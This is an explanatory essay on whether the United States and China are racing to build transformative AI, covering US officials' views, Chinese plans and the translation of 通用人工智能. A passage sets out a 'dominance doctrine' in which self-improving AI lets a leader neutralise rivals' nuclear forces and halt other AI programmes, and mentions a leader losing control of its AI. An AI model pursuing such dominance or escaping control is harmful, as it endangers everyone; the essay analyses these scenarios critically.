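# Are the United States and China in a race to build transformative AI? How governments, engineers and companies see it

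## What would count as a race to transformative AI?

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI). American politicians, security officials and technology executives often say the two countries are in a race, in which the first to build a very powerful form of AI will gain lasting dominance. The Trump administration based its AI Action Plan of July 2025 on that idea and titled it "Winning the Race". Critics reply that the Chinese government has other goals for AI, or that the leading companies are mainly racing one another.

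Neither country has a single view of AI, so it helps to distinguish the four groups that matter most here. US security officials work in the White House, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the departments that control exports. Chinese government bodies, from the State Council (the national cabinet) down to city governments, write the plans and hand out public money. Chinese engineers and founders build models at companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Western labs are the mainly American companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

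### The vocabulary

Transformative AI means AI whose effects on the economy and society would rival those of the Industrial Revolution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability and means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Some definitions are stricter. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires AI to perform most tasks at the level of the most competent people, while *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires that level in every cognitive domain. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", so a Chinese official who calls for it may mean something far more modest.

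Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Since September 2026, the White House has also preferred this term for advanced AI in general, which makes American statements harder to interpret too. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, and compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run models.

AGI and transformative AI may not arrive together. Rendall and colleagues think AGI could match or exceed the Industrial Revolution in its consequences, but they also report the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change an economy. A country could therefore reach AGI first and see the transformation arrive slowly, or see it happen first somewhere else. A government could also try to transform its economy with AI without caring much about AGI.

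### How the phrase spread

The first talk of an AI race was about weapons. In 2015, AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that autonomous weapons could start "a global AI arms race". In 2017, China's State Council issued a national AI plan that included building a "first-mover advantage", and Russian President Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) responded to this new rhetoric by assessing the risks of the race *narrative* separately from the risks of an *actual* race, a distinction that still shapes the debate. They thought the talk had some basis, since companies were already competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced ambitious goals. But people can act on a story about a race, for instance by cutting corners on safety, before any race exists. In *AGI*,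 a talk the following year, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) listed competitions over talent, business applications, emerging markets and military uses, and stressed that there were many of them.

Politicians have used the term "arms race" more loosely. In 2018 Michael Griffin, then a US under secretary of defense, said there might be an AI arms race but "we're not yet in it". *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) quotes his remark alongside later, more alarmed ones. In a Democratic presidential debate in late 2019, Andrew Yang said the United States was potentially losing the AI arms race to China, citing China's data and research spending, neither of which is a weapon. *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (Pascal and Hwang 2019) starts from Yang's claim.

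### Three contests with one name

People now use "the AI race" for at least three contests. In the threshold contest, each side tries to reach a given capability, such as AGI or superintelligence, before the other. In the military contest, each tries to field better AI in its armed forces and intelligence agencies. In the diffusion contest, each tries to spread AI through industry, government and daily life at home, and to sell chips, models and services abroad.

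Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, divide the competition more finely, into five races: to innovate, to bring AI into national security, to bring it into the economy, to supply the world's AI infrastructure, and a "race to the bottom" on safety that both countries should want to avoid. The first two correspond to the threshold and military contests, and the next two make up the diffusion contest. The race to the bottom is better understood as a side effect of the others, since nobody is trying to win it.

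The phrase "arms race" fits the military contest best, and even there scholars use it warily. Scharre compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which armies used but nobody would call weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a label for AI competition as a whole and to prefer "technology race", while accepting that an arms race in military AI could take place within it.

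David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, by contrast defined winning the diffusion contest by market share, saying that America is winning if 80 percent of the world uses American technology. Such a contest can matter a great deal even if it never ends. Scharre points out that between 1830 and 1890 Britain and Germany more than doubled their output per person, while Russia, which industrialised late, increased its own by only 7 percent. The difference showed in wealth and later in military power.

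The distinction matters because a policy that helps in one contest can hurt in another. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) argues that a government that expects AI to decide a war will restrict access to its best systems, whereas one that wants economic supremacy will sell them. Selling advanced American chips to China is a mistake on the first view but may be good business on the second. An official who promises to "win the AI race" could mean either policy.

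### Decisive strategic advantage and the finish line

The urgency of the threshold contest comes from the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularised the term in 2014, used it to mean a lead that would allow "complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race to AGI makes sense only if the winner would gain something like this advantage. They write that a race needs a defined end state and that "there is no GDP race", because a country that falls behind in ordinary economic growth can still catch up. The military and diffusion contests can likewise continue for as long as the rivals exist. A military lead would end the competition only if it grew into a decisive strategic advantage.

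Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, denies that AI has a finish line of this kind. Kahl (2026) argues in the *Foreign Affairs* article *The Myth of the AI Race* that the competition is splitting into several domains: frontier models, computing infrastructure, global standards, and physical systems such as robots and factories. He thinks a lead in one domain does not automatically bring a lead in another, so the most likely result is two AI powers with strengths in different domains. This argument is persuasive about current AI, but less so for people who expect superintelligence, because they think a sufficiently capable system would soon bring a lead in the other domains too.

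*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), a critique by two law professors published by Lawfare, argues that AI has no equivalent of the Moon landing, which gave the space race a clear winner. It also argues that knowledge spreads to competitors. OpenAI kept quiet about how o1, its first "reasoning" model, worked when it released the model in September 2024, but competitors learned from the release that the approach succeeded, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted decades, because they depend on factories and manufacturing skill that is hard to acquire. They think AI research spreads more easily, through papers, departing employees and the outputs of models. On this view, a country could win lastingly only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's capacity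 for AI research or frightening it into permanent submission.

Believers in a finish line would accept much of that last sentence. They think AI could make such a victory cheap. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this view the "dominance doctrine" and set out its steps, without endorsing it:

1. AI systems become able to do most of the work of AI research, so progress no longer waits for human researchers.
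2. Each generation of AI speeds up the next, and whoever gets there first pulls further ahead.
3. The leader uses its AI to develop weapons, cyberattacks and missile defences that can neutralise a rival's forces, including its nuclear ones.
4. By threat or by force, the leader then stops every other AI programme.

The second step matters a great deal, as a simple example shows. If one country is six months ahead and capability, on some agreed scale, doubles once a year, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. If self-improving AI cuts the doubling time to one month, the same six-month lead amounts to six doublings, making the leader's systems 64 times as capable.

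Arbel and Tokson accept the form of this argument but doubt that the doublings would last. They write that diminishing returns are normal in technology and that chips, factories and electricity would eventually hold the leader back. If the burst runs out after a few months, the follower goes through the same burst a little later and the gap closes again. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add obstacles that would remain even if the burst continued. A small lead in capability may not be enough to dominate anyone. The follower might sabotage the leader's data centers or steal its model, since in 2025 the labs' security was well short of what could stop a determined state. The leader might also lose control of its own AI, in which case no country would hold the advantage. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, also thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces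 even against superintelligence.

So a finish line is possible, but only if self-improvement is fast and lasting, and the leader keeps its secrets and stays in control. Nobody can yet check whether all these conditions will hold, although Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of self-improvement are arguably visible in the work that AI coding agents already do. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) advise governments to plan for several possibilities, including continued uneven progress and acceleration towards superintelligence.

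Whether a race exists, though, depends more on what the participants believe than on who is right. Two expeditions hurrying to reach the same buried treasure are racing even if there is no treasure. Arbel and Tokson make a strong case that governments would be unwise to race, but governments could still be racing.

### Four tests

Political scientists faced a similar problem in distinguishing arms races from ordinary military spending. Scharre applied a definition that Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. It requires two or more countries of roughly comparable strength, with closely linked foreign and defense policies, whose military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year and arms-race growth above 10 percent. The growth must also come from the rivalry, not from domestic causes. Scharre judged that the United States and China arguably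 met the conditions about strength and linked policies but not the one about spending. By one estimate, the Pentagon put $5 billion into AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. Scharre's method is more useful now than his verdict, because that figure is old, covers only one side, and leaves out the private money that already made up most AI investment.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum supply the part about motive. On their definition, a country races to AGI if its decisions about frontier AI are driven primarily by the aim of getting there faster than others. Wallace's conditions and theirs suggest four tests for a race between two countries:

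1. Both sides seek the same goal. The test fails if one wants superintelligence and the other mostly wants AI in its factories.
2. Both think being first matters, so that arriving a year late would be a serious loss and not just a smaller profit.
3. Both commit resources to match, in money, chips, electricity and people.
4. Each changes its behaviour in response to the other, and would act differently if the other dropped out.

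Both countries have to pass. If only Washington does, then the United States is racing and there is still no two-sided race.

Much of the diffusion contest may resemble the competition between two supermarket chains in the same city. The chains want the same customers, spend heavily on new stores, and quickly match each other's price cuts, so they easily pass three of the tests. One may eventually go bankrupt, but they are not racing to a finish, because neither can win for good by being first when shoppers can switch back.

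Speed alone does not show that developers are in a race. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines a group of chess champions playing aggressively and asks whether that alone makes the scene a tournament. Grace argues that developers can go fast, and say they are racing, when going fast is not clearly good even for them. That argument bears on whether they should race, while the tests above concern only what each side wants and how it reacts.

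### Weighing words against decisions

Much of the evidence is what people say, and all four groups have reasons to slant it. An American official may sincerely believe in a Chinese threat and also need it to justify a budget. Companies that want government contracts or lighter rules benefit from the same threat. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the industry's version through newspaper ads, white papers and congressional hearings, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) links the race framing to American reluctance to regulate AI. A claim can be true even if the speaker has a motive for making it, but hearing it repeated by many people with the same motive adds little evidence.

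Chinese officials and founders have reasons to exaggerate some things and conceal others. A ministry might play down its ambitions to avoid provoking tighter American export controls, while a city government might inflate its own to please Beijing. A founder might talk about AGI to attract recruits and investors, but keep quiet about where the company gets its chips. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and they reasonably add the qualification "at any rate in public".

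Internal documents are usually better evidence than speeches, though outsiders rarely see them and officials often write them to win an argument with another office. Budgets show priorities, but a single data center can serve AGI research, online shopping and an army. The strongest evidence is a decision that requires a government or company to give something up and that would make little sense if it had no rival. In July 2025 the Trump administration called it "imperative" to win the race. That December the president announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, the company's second most powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. Rendall and colleagues take such decisions as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. That is a reasonable inference about the threshold contest, but a government that cared mostly about market share could have allowed the same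 sales in order to win.

CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* warns that there are so many AI statistics, and so little agreement on which ones matter, that an "artful selection" can support any story about who is ahead. Even fairly chosen statistics may not show whether there is a race, because two countries can be at similar levels either because each is chasing the other or because both are following the same published research.

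## How do US national security officials see the race?

American officials were talking about an AI race with China before many of them had AGI in mind. The fullest early statement came in 2021 from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that advised Congress and the White House. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021) reported that its 15 members included senior figures from Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. Technology companies therefore helped shape the official view from the start.

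### A contest for leadership

The commissioners wanted the United States to win, but they did not think winning meant building a particular machine first. In NSCAI's *Final Report* (2021), they wrote that the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon", because AI is not a single breakthrough. The chapter on China, *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, set a goal of long-term American leadership across technology as a whole, and its summary does not mention AGI. In the near term, Schmidt and Work wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. Their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* also asked for $40 billion for federal AI research and perhaps $35 billion for domestic chip factories.

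Most of the commissioners' evidence about China concerned its abilities. The United States was still ahead on the leading indexes of AI progress, but the gap was closing. Chinese firms had made advances in facial recognition and language processing, and Chinese researchers were publishing respected papers. As evidence of China's intentions, the commissioners cited Beijing's AI plans for ministries, universities and companies, and its ambition to lead the world in AI within a decade. They added that China's progress would not worry them on security grounds if it did not have an authoritarian government that threatened American interests. On that reasoning, the danger depends on who leads and would be much the same for any important technology.

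The commissioners also proposed a regular high-level dialogue with Beijing and warned that cutting research and trade ties would hurt Americans. These positions suggest they did not think a lead of a few months could decide the whole race.

Some of the commission's leaders used starker language in public. Robert Work, the vice chair, said the Chinese had decided to supplant the United States by becoming "the world's technological engine", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NSCAI Commissioners on the Importance of AI*. Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's former executive director, later said at an event reported by George Washington University that the competition was zero-sum because whoever came first would set the rules for everyone else. He guessed that Beijing saw it the same way, qualifying his comment about "the Chinese mindset" with "I think".

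### The reasoning of Biden's advisers

In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described two premises he brought to office in 2021. One was that China was set on replacing America as the top power in the world economy, in technology, in military strength and in diplomacy. The other was that the two countries would have to live alongside each other however that competition went. In 2022 Sullivan ran a planning exercise from the White House Situation Room on how an AI arms race might unfold. According to *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*, the scenarios ranged from trade wars to real wars and may have included the arrival of AGI.

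In September 2022 Sullivan announced that the United States must keep "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Previously, the United States had aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. The first broad controls on chip sales to China followed in October. Sullivan says his team was already convinced, before ChatGPT was released in November, that AI would transform "basically everything" and that compute was the key to it.

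After ChatGPT's release, officials worried more about AGI in particular. Transformer names three ideas that became popular in Washington policy circles: "short timelines", "fast takeoffs" and decisive strategic advantage. The argument joining them is roughly that AGI may be only a few years away, and that the last stretch may go so fast that a government that waits for proof will react too late. The first country to build AGI can use it to stay ahead, so a country that is slightly behind at the critical moment may never catch up. On this view, the United States should slow China down well before that moment by restricting its access to chips, because American companies and their allies control the supply.

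Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy on Biden's National Security Council, said in a September 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, that he expected transformative capabilities within three years. He thought that even someone who put the chance at only 60 or 70 percent should prepare for them, and that "we shouldn't try to make this a close race". In his view, China already had the engineers, electricity and money, and lacked only the hardware.

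Chhabra also saw almost no chance of stopping China from eventually making its own advanced chips, so the controls could only delay it. A delay of a few years has some military value regardless, but it matters far more if something decisive happens during those years, so Chhabra's case depends heavily on when powerful AI arrives. By the time of the interview, Chhabra was head of national security policy at Anthropic, which expects powerful AI soon and lobbies for tighter controls. That is a reason to discount the forecast a little, though people were already making the main points of the argument while Chhabra was still in government.

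Frontier AI also seems to have mattered more to these officials than the traditional military uses of chips. Chhabra recalled that in 2022 the easiest argument for outsiders to grasp was that advanced chips help design nuclear weapons and model their effects. But those uses need so few chips that export controls aimed mainly at them would have had little effect. Chhabra's interviewer, Jordan Schneider, put their share at no more than about 2 percent.

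Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a column published days before Biden left office, is the most quoted account of his administration's private views. It reports that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China, and that every move was meant "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". The officials "basically" told the reporters that nothing else mattered. This is good evidence that China dominated the officials' thinking, but weaker evidence about AGI, because the reporters were summarising unnamed people and "AI punch" could mean a general lead in AI as easily as reaching AGI first. The column also predicts that the race will not have a single winner, but that is the reporters' opinion, not Sullivan's.

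Sullivan's statements under his own name are more moderate than the full argument. He says that more compute would help the United States "sustain and extend a lead", particularly for national security uses, but does not claim that the lead would end the competition. In an interview that 80,000 Hours republished, he called competition a "chronic condition" of relations with China that no grand bargain could cure, and argued for competing hard while keeping enough guardrails to prevent a war. When a reporter asked in January 2025 what the greatest threat to national security was, Sullivan named the speed of AI rather than China or Russia, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025).

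Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, was less convinced that slowing China would work. She called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand" and described the controls as speed bumps, according to *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*. The White House had wanted to restrict more items than her department did. Transformer, citing WIRED, traces the key work on the controls to a small group that included Chhabra, White House technology adviser Ben Buchanan, and Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford. So a few people who took AGI seriously could shape policy without the rest of the government sharing their forecast.

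### The proposal for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a permanent body that advises Congress, urged Congress as its top recommendation to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The recommendation also appears in USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). Under the proposal, Congress would let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. The secretary of defense would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that lets defense orders be filled before others.

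The commissioners defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and that would also surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only matched people would meet the first standard but not the second, which describes something close to superintelligence. The people running a programme with a deadline and a budget would need to know which of the two they were building.

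The USCC's evidence about China is detailed, but little of it concerns AGI. The commissioners cite an estimate that China had put over $150 billion of state-led investment into chips since 2014, and a government target to raise national computing power by half between 2023 and 2025. They count about 50 Chinese companies developing AI models by June 2024. They also report weaknesses. Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, had said that Chinese firms were at least two years behind, and regulators required companies to test their chatbots with tens of thousands of questions to check that the answers were politically safe.

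The commissioners say Beijing wants to replace an old model of economic growth, end its dependence on foreign "chokepoint" technologies, and prepare for a possible conflict over Taiwan. They also say China wants to dominate the technologies of the future and overtake the United States. But they do not show that China had an AGI programme for the American one to beat.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, explained in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) why this did not trouble him. He said Americans should assume that China could surprise them at any time, and should not wait for intelligence agencies to report that it was further ahead than anyone had thought. Randall Schriver, the vice chair, was more worried about being "asleep at the switch" while China surged ahead than about light regulation. Both spoke soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek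 startled Washington with its R1 model, and Schriver thought the timing would help efforts to tighten export controls.

Whether it is reasonable to race without knowing the rival's plans depends on how one ranks the outcomes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lay out the ranking that supporters of racing seem to assume, with illustrative scores:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | US 3, China 3 | US 0, China 4 |
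| **US races** | US 4, China 0 | US 2, China 2 |

With these numbers, the United States does better by racing whether China holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0). A government that accepts these numbers can decide to race without knowing what Beijing intends, which is roughly Kuiken's position.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the numbers. They argue that racing makes catastrophes more likely for the winner too, for example by giving rivals a reason to start a preventive war or by leaving too little time to make the AI controllable. If those dangers cut the value of racing while China holds back from 4 to 2.5, the United States does better to hold back too, and evidence about Chinese intentions becomes essential. When Axios asked Kuiken about losing control of AGI, he acknowledged risks along the way but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese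 one. That preference does not settle whether the United States would be wise to hurry if China is not hurrying.

### Winning as market share

The Trump administration kept the word "race" but changed the goal. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan's opening lines, quoted in Asia Times, say that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. They also compare the contest to the space race, a comparison the NSCAI had rejected four years earlier. Unlike the first Moon landing, however, the lead in ecosystem size can change hands from year to year.

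The plan contains over 90 policy actions, including a programme to export American AI. Its discussion of China has little to do with AGI. Writing in The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke highlight its concerns about political censorship in Chinese models and about Chinese companies' influence on international standards for facial recognition and surveillance, both of which relate to whose products the world will use.

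Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, wanted most of the world to use American chips, models and applications. He said in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) that "the metric is market share". His boss, David Sacks, also measured victory by market share. One way to measure it would be to count tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, but Axios pointed out that this would be hard, especially for Chinese systems. According to Transformer, Krishnan also dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction that events had "effectively proven wrong".

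How these officials define winning the race explains their views on chip sales. Krishnan argued that selling American chips in China takes revenue from Huawei, China's main chip designer, and so slows its progress. Sullivan thinks that selling China the Nvidia H200 solves its biggest problem in frontier AI. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* claims that the critics' case depends on superintelligence being near, and that AI progress had plateaued. The claim about a plateau now looks wrong. The claim about the critics is only partly right, since Sullivan also objects that China could use the chips for ordinary military and intelligence purposes, which would matter even if superintelligence were decades away.

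Trump's advisers thought about military power as well as sales. In June 2025 Sacks said on his podcast that drones and robots would make up the armies of the future, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported. Senator Ted Cruz told an audience that the winning nation's values "will dominate AI", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), and used this to argue for putting the race ahead of safety regulation. People with these different views of the prize could all support beating China and still disagree about whether to sell it chips.

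### Mixed signals in 2026

More capable models made the administration's doubts about AGI harder to maintain. By May 2026 the labs' latest systems had "spooked" leaders across the government, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026), but they could not agree on whether federal officials should review new models for safety. In a letter quoted in Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026), Senator Jim Banks described the difficulty as a "dual mandate" to win the race while handling the security problems that came with it.

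Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who became Washington's lead negotiator with Beijing on AI, wrote that spring that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. He has also claimed that America is ahead, and official estimates put it ahead by a small margin. Sacks had put China three to six months behind in 2025, and in 2026 the Commerce Department judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier, as AsiaOne's *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports. These figures do not show that the gap widened, because Sacks, an adviser, was estimating for all of China, while the department assessed a single model.

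In September Trump dismissed AI executives' calls for regulation as a "hoax" and said that all the country needed was a strong president. His slogan for the competition, "whoever wins AI, wins", does not specify what there is to win. In October he announced a Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Putting Clayton in charge suggests that the White House had come to see advanced AI as a security matter as well as an export industry. The task force's name is weaker evidence of its views, because the White House now uses the term "superintelligence" loosely.

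In early November, Trump accepted guardrails on AI, provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later, he told foreign leaders that AI needed careful management but that his government opposed any robust form of regulation. Concern about China limited how much caution he would accept, much as it had for Biden's officials, but he still had not said what losing the race would mean.

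### What officials know about Beijing's aims

Officials have much better evidence of China's capabilities than of its leaders' intentions. The intelligence agencies' public threat assessment of March 2025 attributed to China a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. The Pentagon's annual reports on China's armed forces stress "intelligentized" warfare, the Chinese military's term for fighting with AI throughout its weapons and command systems. These are serious ambitions that fit the diffusion and military contests well, but neither amounts to a finding that Beijing is trying to reach AGI first. Classified assessments could contain such a finding, but the officials who favour racing have not pointed to one in public.

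Outside experts have told Congress the opposite. In April 2026, the Brookings scholar Kyle Chan told the House committee on competition with China that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI. Chan (2026) described an effort covering chips, data centers, models and applications. A country can build all of that for its economy and military and still end up with much of what it would need for AGI.

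In September 2026 the US government accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, "likely with Chinese government awareness". If the accusation is true, it shows that Chinese firms want to stay close to the frontier and that Beijing tolerates their methods. But awareness doesn't mean that Beijing directed the copying, and copying a leader's models helps a company keep up more than it helps it get ahead.

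In 2024 a large US delegation met Chinese officials in Switzerland to discuss the dangers of AI. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports, citing four people who attended, that the Chinese side treated the fear of runaway AI as "almost theoretical" and soon turned the conversation to export controls. Sullivan thinks this was because Beijing sees any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. The Chinese delegates may have been concealing their government's interest in AGI. But if they meant what they said, they did not share the belief that had brought the Americans there, that a dangerous breakthrough was near.

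## Is the Chinese government trying to reach AGI first?

Chinese leaders' plans for their own ministries and provinces are better evidence of their aims than what their delegates tell Americans, because lower officials use the plans to decide where to direct money and effort. The four most important national texts are an AI plan from 2017, a line from a Communist Party meeting in 2023, the "AI+" plan of 2025, and the Five-Year Plan that began in 2026.

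### The plans in order

The State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017, summarised in OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan*, calls for China's AI industry to match its competitors by 2020, lead the world in some fields by 2025 and make China the "primary" centre of AI innovation by 2030. By then the industry should be worth 1 trillion yuan and related industries 10 trillion. A country could meet all of these goals without building AGI. The plan does include a research topic called "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory", but it is one topic in a long plan, with no deadline of its own. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, treats that phrase as the start of a long official pursuit of AGI.

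In April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo (the group of about two dozen leaders who run the Party) stressed the "development of artificial general intelligence" and the need for an "innovation ecosystem" around it. In early 2025 ChinaTalk staged a debate about China's intentions between an invented Believer and an invented Skeptic, in which the Skeptic concedes that top leaders had never used the term before. The official press often explains new phrases from the leadership, and a couple of months after the Politburo's statement an article in *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, explained this one. Its author contrasted "specialized AI" with AI that can do many tasks, and wrote that general-purpose AI was still in its "early stages".

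The State Council's AI+ plan of August 2025 sets the firmest numerical targets, and they are for adoption. It calls for the use of AI devices, agents and similar applications to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The plan covers six areas, from scientific research to public administration, and does not mention AGI. China could meet the 2030 target with the kinds of AI phones, factory software and office agents that already exist.

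The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the national legislature adopted in March 2026, is China's main policy document for the years to 2030. It encourages work on multimodal models, agents, robots and "swarm intelligence", and calls for China to "explore development paths" for AGI (通用人工智能). According to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), the plan is the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The mention takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document, according to *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

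The drafters wrote much more about other kinds of AI. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the 2021 plan. Johanna Costigan pointed out in the same collection that the government's annual work report, which the premier presented at the same session, did not mention AGI. She concludes that Beijing considers AGI worth researching but not urgent.

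Even half a sentence in a Five-Year Plan can matter. One commenter on the LessWrong post argued that the plan's priorities usually feed into the promotion criteria for provincial leaders, so it commits resources in a way that the 2017 plan did not. That is a fair point, although it is hard to assess a leader's performance against an instruction to "explore".

### What 通用人工智能 means

Whether the Politburo and the planners were talking about AGI at all depends partly on how 通用人工智能 is translated. 人工智能 is the ordinary Chinese for "artificial intelligence". 通用 means "general" in the sense of "for general use", as in the Chinese names of General Motors and General Electric. Its usual opposite is 专用, "for a special use". A program that only recognises faces is 专用, while a chatbot that can translate, write code and plan a holiday is arguably 通用, even if it does some of that work much worse than a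 capable human. The full term can therefore refer to a product already on sale or to a machine that does not yet exist.

Translators disagree about whether to render the Chinese term as "general-purpose AI" or "artificial general intelligence". Costigan prefers "general-purpose" because she thinks the term describes a tool with general uses, whereas American definitions of AGI usually concern human-like intelligence. Xinhua, the state news agency, chose "artificial general intelligence" when it reported the draft plan in *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). Xinhua's translators do not set policy, but their wording would be an odd choice if the government wanted to deny any interest in AGI.

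The surrounding text is a better guide to the meaning of 通用人工智能 than a dictionary. The *People's Daily* article suggests the modest meaning for 2023, but the Five-Year Plan is harder to read that way. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), by AI Safety in China, reports that the plan also calls for developing "general-purpose large models" and industry-specific models in parallel. The drafters therefore already had a name for the general-purpose systems on the market, and they would not need to explore paths to something companies already sell. By 通用人工智能 they probably meant something more advanced. But the wording does not set a target, since it leaves open both how long the work will take and which method will succeed.

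### Different offices, different interests

Xi Jinping has spoken of AI mainly as a source of national strength. At a Politburo study session in October 2018, he described it as a "key strategic lever" in global technological competition and urged scientists to venture into the field's "uncharted zones". At another session, in April 2025, he asked for advances in basic theory and for wide use of AI. Johnson acknowledges that Xi did not use the term AGI in 2018, and calls the 2025 remarks a "tacit endorsement" of AGI.

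Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who leads the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, has come closest to rejecting the idea of a race outright. He said China "will not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". ChinaTalk's Believer replies that this is diplomacy, meant to avoid alarming the Americans. That may be so, but Ding's commission is an obvious body to run a crash programme, so his remark deserves more weight than the same words from a diplomat.

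The State Council, which issued the 2017 and AI+ plans, writes mostly about diffusion. So does the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy and oversees computing infrastructure. Both measure success by economic output, and that measure has barely changed in nine years. In March 2026 the NDRC's head, Zheng Shanjie, cited a projection that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030, the same figure the State Council had used for related industries in 2017.

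Among the national ministries, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) has probably come closest to running an AGI programme. After the 2023 Politburo meeting, it made 通用人工智能 ("general artificial intelligence") a focus of a funding round. But the round also covered the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces, and the projects aimed for data centers with 1,024 AI chips by 2025, when American companies were building clusters about a hundred times as large. In March 2026 MIIT's minister, Li Lecheng, chose to "especially emphasize" safety and said that AI must remain under people's control. At the same round of press conferences, the science minister, Yin Hejun, mentioned AI only briefly, in a list of frontier technologies that needed stronger research.

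The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, deals mostly with risk and has been willing to delay product releases. Baidu demonstrated its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023 but had to hold back the public release for months while the regulator finished its rules and granted a licence. Such delays suggest that the government is not in a hurry to win a race, but they are limited evidence about AGI because Baidu could keep training models while it waited for approval.

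Local governments talk about AGI most freely. In 2020 the city of Beijing helped found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, with support from the science and education ministries, to build "general intelligent agents" with core human cognitive abilities, which is close to the Western meaning of AGI. In 2023 the city published measures for pooling compute, funding research on large models and "exploring new paths toward AGI" through robots and brain-inspired systems. National planners later used a similar phrase. Shanghai announced an AGI programme in April 2025.

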